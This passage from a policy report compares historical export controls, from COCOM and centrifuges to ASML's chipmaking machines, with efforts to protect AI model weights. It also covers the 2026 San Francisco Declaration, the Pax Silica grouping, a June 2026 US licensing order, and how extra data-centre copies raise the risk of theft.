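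The controls therefore took up legitimate researchers' time while spyware companies kept finding customers. American controls on encryption had failed in a similar way, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The United States had classed strong encryption as a munition, but knowledge of it spread through publications and open-source software, and the government had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000.

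### Chipmaking equipment

Restrictions on chipmaking equipment are the closest case to AI because they are partly meant to slow China's development of advanced AI. Most of the critical machines come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. It also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the best of which can produce fairly advanced chips if the chipmaker prints some layers several times.

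ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government, under pressure from the first Trump administration, let an export licence lapse in 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' exports of chipmaking equipment without waiting for its allies. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, and Dutch controls on the newer DUV immersion machines followed that September.

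Washington next restricted two older immersion models, using its authority over the American technology they contain. The Dutch government began licensing them itself almost a year later, in September 2024. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said it was "getting harder and harder" to present the restrictions as a matter of national security, according to Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*.

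Chinese chipmakers used these gaps to stockpile equipment. According to Mint's *US-China tech war*, ASML expected in January 2024 to lose 10 to 15 percent of its equipment sales in China to the curbs, but its Chinese sales grew that year as customers bought the machines they could still get. In the second quarter of 2024, China accounted for about half of ASML's equipment sales and about half of the revenue of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

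### The fight over the MATCH Act

Because of these stockpiles, servicing now gives suppliers more influence than new sales do. More than 300 ASML machines operate in China, and IO+ reported that production at Chinese plants would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

The MATCH Act, a bill that American senators of both parties introduced in April 2026, targets servicing as well as sales. It would give allies 150 days, extendable by 90, to adopt comparable controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department itself would have to restrict their companies' equipment under certain conditions (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). In late November supporters were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence bill.

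The Dutch government has lobbied openly against the bill. "We will not simply be told what to do," said trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as quoted in Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. ASML's finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban would cost the company 14 to 15 percent of revenue. ASML expects China to account for about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29 percent in 2025.

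The Dutch can also point out that Washington has loosened its own controls, which makes it hard to ask ASML to give up sales to protect the American lead over China. In December 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers. American policy once aimed to keep China four to five years behind in chips, but the margin is now closer to six to 18 months, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute.

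ASML argues that tighter controls would speed up China's development of its own machines. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its claim has some historical support. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that Europe, Russia and China each paid for a satellite navigation system to avoid depending on the American one. But China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before 2019, so the controls added urgency to an existing push for self-sufficiency.

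### What the chip controls have achieved

The clearest effect of export controls on chipmaking machines is that no Chinese company is known to sell chips made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Controls on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines came too late to prevent their use as a partial substitute. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China, which the manufacturer could produce on DUV machines, but at higher cost.

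In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced working chips, and sources thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. If they are right, refusing to sell China the machines will have delayed it by about a decade, counting from 2019. The former employees' knowledge may have shortened the delay, much as Khan's knowledge did for Pakistan.

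The gap in AI itself is smaller. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and attributes this partly to America's advantage in computing power. Smuggled chips, distillation and better methods all narrow the gap, and nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls.

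*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND report (Giambertoni, 2026), considers the restrictions on ASML necessary but warns that they reduce the revenue that funds research on which American AI hardware also depends. The two positions are compatible because a control that cannot stop the spread may still be worth having for the delay it causes.

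### RAND's model of buying time

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, RAND economist Sytsma (2026) tries to explain why such controls weaken even when governments do not relax them. Sytsma assumes that an actor will try to acquire an AI capability if it is worth more to that actor than it costs. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. The governments running the controls, which Sytsma calls the regime, will tolerate only so much access to the capability and can sustain only so much enforcement.

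Falling costs steadily increase the number of actors that export controls have to restrain. The controls make a capability more expensive, which deters actors for whom it is barely worth having, but not a state that wants it at almost any price.

When the cost of reproducing a capability is falling quickly, controls that raise it delay buyers only briefly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cost halves every eight months. Controls that multiply it by k would then delay every would-be buyer by 8 × log₂(k) months. Doubling the cost would add eight months, quadrupling it would add 16, and raising it tenfold would add only about 27.

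Suppose five actors would pay $1 billion, 40 would pay $125 million and 300 would pay $16 million. Without controls, the number of willing buyers would grow from five to 40 after two years and to 300 after four. Controls that quadrupled the cost would delay each increase by 16 months. If monitoring each actor cost $2 million a year, the annual cost of monitoring would still eventually rise from $10 million to $600 million.

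Sytsma treats failure as avoidable. Governments can extend the delay by investing in enforcement that stays affordable as the number of actors grows. They should use the time to build defences and to control whatever else an actor needs to use the capability to cause harm. For instance, a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous only if someone can also obtain laboratory equipment and biological material, which the Australia Group already tries to control.

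The assumption that costs fall steadily fits ordinary imitation better than the theft of weights, which avoids most of the cost at once. In Sytsma's terms, good security at the developer therefore also raises the cost of acquisition. The model is deliberately simplified, so it gives a reason to expect delay but cannot predict how long any particular control will last.

### How the cases compare with AI

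| Case | How easy a breach is to detect | Suppliers | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM and machine tools | Should have been easy, but took about four years | A few companies, mostly in member countries | National licensing, with American sanctions from 1988 | Eight machines sold, delay disputed |
| Centrifuges | Stolen designs hard to detect, enrichment plants easier | Few for whole plants, many for parts | National licensing, required by the UN since 2004 | A bomb about ten years after the theft, then sales to three more countries |
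| Chemical and biological items | Bulk purchases traceable, small laboratories hard to find | Many | National licensing and a no-undercut rule, backed by treaties | Slower and costlier programmes |
| Intrusion software | Very hard | Many, including individuals | Uneven national rules | Little visible effect on spyware, and a burden on researchers |
| Chipmaking equipment | Fairly easy for new machines, harder for parts and knowledge | One for EUV, a few for other machines | National licensing under American pressure | No known commercial EUV production in China by late 2026 |

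Copying a model's weights is as hard to detect as copying intrusion software, and a copy costs almost nothing. Training a frontier model, however, takes a data centre that satellites can photograph. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts AI development with nuclear programmes, which have large plants, and calls it "fundamentally unverifiable". That description is too strong for frontier models in training, but it fits a stolen copy on a closed network.

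Algorithmic secrets resemble Khan's centrifuge designs. An employee can carry them abroad, but they are of limited use without equipment that few companies make. Controls on chips and chipmaking machines can therefore reduce what a thief gains from a stolen training method, unless the method itself reduces the need for that equipment.

Few companies can train a frontier model, which should make the technology easier to control, as it does with EUV machines. But several of the strongest developers are Chinese, and some publish their weights. A supplier group without China would leave out the main alternative source, while one that included China and worked by consensus would give Beijing a veto.

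Weights also differ from everything in the table because their owners mostly don't want to export them. Toshiba Machine, by contrast, wanted to make its sale and hid it from its government. Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse to hand over the weights of their best models, so a licensing rule like the one the United States briefly applied to AI models in June 2026 adds little protection against theft. Such a rule can restrict which foreigners may use a model or whether a developer may publish one.

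## Allied agreements on AI security

Governments have formed supplier groups for nuclear equipment, missiles, chemicals and arms, but not for AI. The closest allied equivalent is the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November 2026. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping that began in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to finished chips.

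### What the San Francisco Declaration covers

The nine partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. In the official text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories declare a "common understanding" that they need to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure.

Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, along with the means of producing them. A technology qualifies if its theft or illicit transfer would give "hostile actors" a real military or intelligence edge or too much economic power over the signatories. It also qualifies if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to their economic and national security.

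The text doesn't mention model weights, but they probably count as software. An unpublished training method is clearly knowledge, even if it exists only in a researcher's memory. The definition covers military and economic harm, so nobody has to establish a thief's motive before deciding that a technology deserves protection. The G20's 2015 pledge, by contrast, depends on motive and covers only theft by computer.

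The definition fits unauthorised distillation less well, because a company that buys a model's answers under a false name acquires neither the weights nor the developer's code. The US government could still call this an unauthorised transfer of knowledge, but another signatory could object that the text defines neither "unauthorized" nor "hostile actors".

Most of the examples of critical infrastructure concern moving goods, such as ports, transport networks, and the energy and computer systems they depend on. A data centre that holds a model's weights could be covered only by a more general phrase, the physical and digital systems "underpinning SI supply chains". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a footnote lets other signatories read it as "artificial intelligence".

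The signatories affirm that protecting these technologies is "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. They do not promise to stop stealing one another's research, and they do not ask China to stop stealing theirs. The US State Department proposed five working groups, one of which would deal with security and resilience, while the others would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, and "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs". Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes preventing leaks of sensitive knowledge as a central aim, a more prominent place than it has in the list of working groups.

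The text creates no legal duties. The signatories call themselves "participants", the usual word in documents that governments don't intend to be binding, rather than "parties", the word used in treaties. They set no deadlines or minimum security level, and they agreed to no inspections or penalties. They stress cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so each country keeps its own rules. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) likewise noted in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that the ten signatories had no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China.

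If an engineer at a data centre in Singapore sold an American developer's training method to a foreign company, Singapore could prosecute the engineer under its own law and would have diplomatic reasons to do so. But the declaration does not specifically commit Singapore to act, and it gives the United States no right to inspect the data centre before or after the leak.

The US government has so far aimed its Pax Silica funding mainly at physical supply chains. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). In August it offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million the government had spent, or whether anyone had won the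 Panama contract. Tracking cargo could help catch smuggled chips but would not prevent the copying of digital files.

### European hesitation

Most Pax Silica members have not signed the San Francisco Declaration. Nine new parties joined the grouping at a summit in Washington in June 2026, as Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported. They included Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. Tao (2026) reported in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* that Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, put the total at 24 countries.

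The EU also joined that month. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced its signature on 25 June, but of the original Pax Silica Declaration, not the San Francisco text. The Commission had confirmed that the original was a political statement with no legal force. France was sceptical even of this non-binding text and described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", a phrase Tao quotes from Euronews.

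Shortly before the San Francisco signing, EU countries objected to the declaration's vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The definitions matter to the Netherlands because, if "sensitive technologies" includes older chipmaking machines, Washington could cite the declaration when it asks the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing them in China.

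Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission would sign the following week, according to A News. By early December, no public report had confirmed that any of them had. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still listed the United States and nine other countries as signatories on 25 November, and Bureaucracy Times listed the same ten on 3 December. The Europeans may just have needed more time.

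Around that time, the German, Swedish and Dutch leaders did sign a different pledge in Paris to develop Europe's own AI industry. CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* lists the leaders of France, Finland and Croatia as the other political signatories. A country could support both texts, but the Paris pledge reflects a wish to depend less on American technology.

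China objected to the San Francisco Declaration, although the text does not name China. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "forming exclusive groupings". Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

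The complaint about exclusivity is accurate, since Pax Silica is meant to reduce dependence on China. The charge of a blockade is harder to support from the declaration alone, which restricts no exports. The United States restricts exports separately, and around the time of the signing its Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

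### Protecting developers and defending everyone else

Smaller groups of allies also issued statements in 2026. The Five Eyes countries issued one in June, and their Five Country Ministerial published a communiqué in August. Britain and Canada announced a partnership in October.

The Five Country Ministerial differs from Pax Silica mainly in who takes part. It brings together ministers responsible for policing, borders and domestic security, whose services can warn a company about a spy. Diplomats and economic officials run Pax Silica, and they know more about trade and investment. Canada and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes but did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. Canada attended Pax Silica's launch only as a guest, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. Japan, South Korea and the UAE signed the declaration but don't belong to the Five Eyes, so a warning shared only within the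 Five Eyes would not reach them.

Governments use "AI security" for two tasks. One is protecting AI developers' weights and methods from theft. The other is protecting hospitals, banks and ministries from attackers who already have a capable model. Even perfect protection of Claude's weights would not have stopped the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, because the hackers used Claude through ordinary accounts.

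Some measures help protect both AI developers and organisations in allied countries, such as hospitals and banks. A developer is a likely target of AI-enabled hacking, and a stolen model could help attackers break into other organisations. But protecting a developer usually means keeping fewer copies of its models and allowing fewer people near them. This conflicts with defending hospitals and banks in allied countries, which means giving many foreigners access, since a hospital can find flaws in its software faster with the best available model.

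Governments that want different things can all promise to cooperate on "AI security". The San Francisco signatories included both theft and misuse in their definition of sensitive technologies, and the proposed working group on security and resilience could concentrate on either. To protect developers, the group would have to settle questions such as who may copy model weights, who inspects the data centres and whom to call after a break-in.

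### The June 2026 licensing order

In June 2026 the US government required a licence to export Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Just Security.

Export rules are hard to apply to an AI service with millions of users. The seller of a machine tool knows the buyer and the delivery address, but an AI developer seldom knows its customers' citizenship. If it can't separate permitted users from prohibited ones within a few days, it may have to shut the service down for everyone. The same rules can apply to the developer's own foreign staff.

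The order showed allies that the US government could cut off a model they relied on, despite their alliance. A British bank that used one of these models to check its software would have lost access as quickly as a customer in any other country. The interruption lasted eighteen days, which is a long time for a team responding to a cyberattack.

The order's effect on allied trust is hard to measure. Nine parties still joined Pax Silica in the same month, but in early December European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had limited access to advanced technology in the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). She concluded that Europe should invest where its dependence is most dangerous.

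Von der Leyen did not mention the June order in those remarks, and she could have meant chips or Chinese minerals as well. The European projects presented in Paris also have older origins. ASML and the French developer Mistral plan to build computing capacity for training AI models in Europe, but ASML had already become Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The order probably strengthened a desire for independence that already existed.

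### What allies and Washington want from each other

US allies want reliable access to the best models and some say in the rules. The United States wants their chipmaking machines, energy, money and cooperation on export controls, but worries that models and methods will leak through these countries. The United States also wants an ally to prove that its data centres are secure before it receives any model weights, while the ally wants guaranteed access before it pays for the security.

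Suppose, with invented figures, that an ally could bring a data centre up to the American standard for $600 million, and that access to the models would be worth $300 million a year for four years, or $1.2 billion in total. If Washington either kept its promise of access for all four years or broke it at the start, the upgrade would be worthwhile only if the ally thought Washington was more than 50 percent likely to keep it. An order like the one in June lowers that estimate, so it may leave the United States with less secure partners.

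In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to write such a bargain into law with its "AI diffusion" rule. The rule would have let 18 close allies import advanced AI chips largely without limits, while most other countries faced caps. Data centre operators could have qualified for larger allowances by meeting security requirements. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, days before companies were due to start complying.

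India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration although they were not among those 18 allies, while Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were on the list but had not signed. Several of the signatories matter because they can supply capital, energy or a good location for data centres, and some also have close business ties with China.

The UAE is the clearest example. It joined Pax Silica early in 2026, and The National reported that Helberg has often praised the trust between the UAE and the United States. The two governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in 2025. Critics of such projects fear that American technology will reach China through a partner that trades with both countries. Neither the UAE's membership in the initiative nor its signature on the declaration lets American officials verify how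 it protects the technology.

Allies have more influence when they control something the United States needs. The Netherlands has ASML, though the Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe wastes part of this advantage because it has no coherent semiconductor policy. Britain regained access to American nuclear weapon designs only after it had built its own bombs, and a capable European AI developer could likewise improve Europe's position. Allies can also download open-weight Chinese models, which may be less capable than the best American models, but the United States cannot withdraw downloaded copies.

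The United States could offer more reliable access without giving up all control. For example, it could promise allied governments 90 days' notice before restricting a model, except when it had evidence of a serious breach. Hospitals and security agencies could use that time to arrange a replacement. The 1958 nuclear agreement required a year's notice before either country stopped exchanging information, but a year would be too long for an AI model found to be dangerous.

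### How extra copies add risk

Every data centre that holds a model's weights gives a thief another place to steal them. Suppose each site has an independent 2 percent chance of compromise each year. A single site then has a 98 percent chance of getting through the year safely. For several sites, the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance at each site and n is the number of sites. With five sites it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent, and with twenty it is 33.2 percent. Better security at every site can offset the larger number of copies.

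| Yearly chance of compromise at each site | One site | Five sites | Twenty sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 33.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

A developer holding weights at twenty sites would need to cut the risk at each to about 0.1 percent to keep the total risk no higher than that of one site at 2 percent. If losing the model would cost $10 billion, adding a second site at 2 percent would raise the expected loss by about $196 million a year. The new site would have to provide at least that much in extra revenue, better service or help from the host country.

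In practice, some sites are riskier than others. Suppose four sites each have a 0.1 percent yearly chance of compromise and a fifth, in a partner country with poor staff vetting, has a 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one is compromised in a year is about 10.4 percent. Making the four safer sites perfectly secure would reduce it only to 10 percent, whereas bringing the fifth up to their standard would reduce it to 0.5 percent. An intelligence service would also look for the weakest site, so improving some sites may raise the risk at the others.

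The risks are not independent either. If all twenty sites use the same login system, a flaw in it could expose all of them at once. In the extreme case where the sites either all fail together or all stay secure, the yearly chance of a theft would stay at 2 percent however many sites there were. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the other nineteen failures would matter little. Most real networks fall between this extreme and full independence, because their sites share software but have different staff, buildings and governments.

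An American company opening a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Singapore would need to consider what local staff can access, who services the machines, and whether the host government can demand entry. It could keep its model weights encrypted except inside specially designed chips, and hold the keys in the United States. This would protect the weights if someone stole a disk, but it would be less effective against a flaw in the chips or an administrator who misused the keys.

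The company could also serve foreign customers from data centres at home, without placing more copies of the model abroad. Messages cross an ocean in a fraction of a second, so most people would hardly notice the delay. But allies might object to sending hospital records or military plans to another country, and they would depend even more on US permission. A local copy would reassure them most if they could keep running it after a dispute, but the United States would be least willing to provide a copy on those terms.

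Governments could reduce the number of sensitive sites by treating models differently according to their capability. A developer might keep its best model at a few heavily guarded sites and put slightly weaker ones in many countries. An extra foreign copy of a weaker model adds little danger if open models are already as capable.

### Proposals for closer cooperation

In June 2026 RAND proposed a framework for cooperation between the United States and Britain. The two countries already share intelligence, protect each other's classified information and have technical experts who can test AI models, so they could try out joint inspections or warning procedures before inviting others. But an agreement between them would not improve security at a data centre in a third country unless they made access to their technology conditional on meeting the same standard.

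Belfield's joint training project for the United States, its allies and companies is much more ambitious. Belfield discusses it alongside three other institutions: national regulation of frontier AI, an international agency to monitor that regulation, and an agreement to keep advanced chips from countries whose rules the agency had not certified. Access to chips would be the main reason to join and obey the rules.

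A joint project would give allies a stake in the models, which might reduce their fear of losing access, and could concentrate the most sensitive work at a few sites. But companies that now compete would have to share their best methods with each other and with staff from several countries, so one spy could learn more than a spy inside any single company. The United States would also have to give its partners a real say, which it was reluctant to do with nuclear weapons even though Britain had helped start the work.

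In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Philip Zelikow, a historian and former American diplomat, and three co-authors propose a coalition centred on threat assessment. They argue that governments need their own understanding of what hostile states could do with the most advanced AI, because private developers can't be expected to investigate the worst military uses alone. The United States would then work with allies to prepare defences.

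Such a coalition could share findings about a model without sharing its weights. If American experts found that a new model could disable a type of power station controller, they could warn Japan and help it repair the controllers. The findings would still need protection, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker. Shared assessments would mainly help allies defend against AI-enabled attacks. They would protect developers only if governments used them to decide which models need the strictest security.

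Zelikow's approach seems the easiest to begin, because it resembles what allied intelligence services already do and puts few copies of anything valuable at risk. A joint training project could do far more to change what allies give to and receive from each other, but few governments or companies have an obvious reason to accept one while American developers are ahead. A serious theft or an AI-enabled disaster might give them a reason.

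### The prospects for stronger commitments

Joint guidance is by far the most likely form of agreement. Agencies from 18 countries published common advice on secure AI development in 2023, and the Five Eyes services have published more since. Guidance requires no new law and no sharing of secrets. It can help a small company that has never considered foreign spies, but a frontier developer already knows most of the basic advice and needs warnings or technical help that a public document can't provide.

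Within a few years, governments could plausibly agree to recognise each other's audits of protection against ordinary criminals, without first settling their whole relationship on AI. Britain, Japan and a few European countries could start with the European baseline standard. Extending the agreement to all ten San Francisco signatories would be harder because their audit systems are very different. Governments are much less likely to recognise each other's audits of defences against foreign states.

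The allies are less likely to agree to binding security duties, at least in a treaty. The United States can ratify a treaty only with the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and President Trump has promised to oppose "globalist" regulation of AI. The allies would also want the United States to accept duties for its own developers, since most of the model weights worth stealing are there.

The US government can bind particular companies more easily by attaching security conditions to chip export licences and suspending the licences of operators who break them. The operator of a data centre in the Gulf would then have enforceable duties without a treaty. This serves American interests better than allied ones, because the conditions place no obligations on the United States. Allies could demand something in return, such as guaranteed notice before exports are cut off, but they would need to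 bargain together.

Allies are least likely to agree on collective penalties for theft. When they jointly blamed China in 2021, they imposed no joint sanctions. EU sanctions require the agreement of every member state, and several San Francisco signatories would risk losing a lot of trade with China. They have not agreed on who counts as a "hostile actor" or whether distillation is theft. A penalty that each government could impose on its own would be more realistic. For example, they could agree that if one of them published convincing evidence that a company was selling a service built on stolen weights, each would consider barring that service from government contracts. This would carry little risk for them, but it would not affect an intelligence service that kept the stolen model for its own use.
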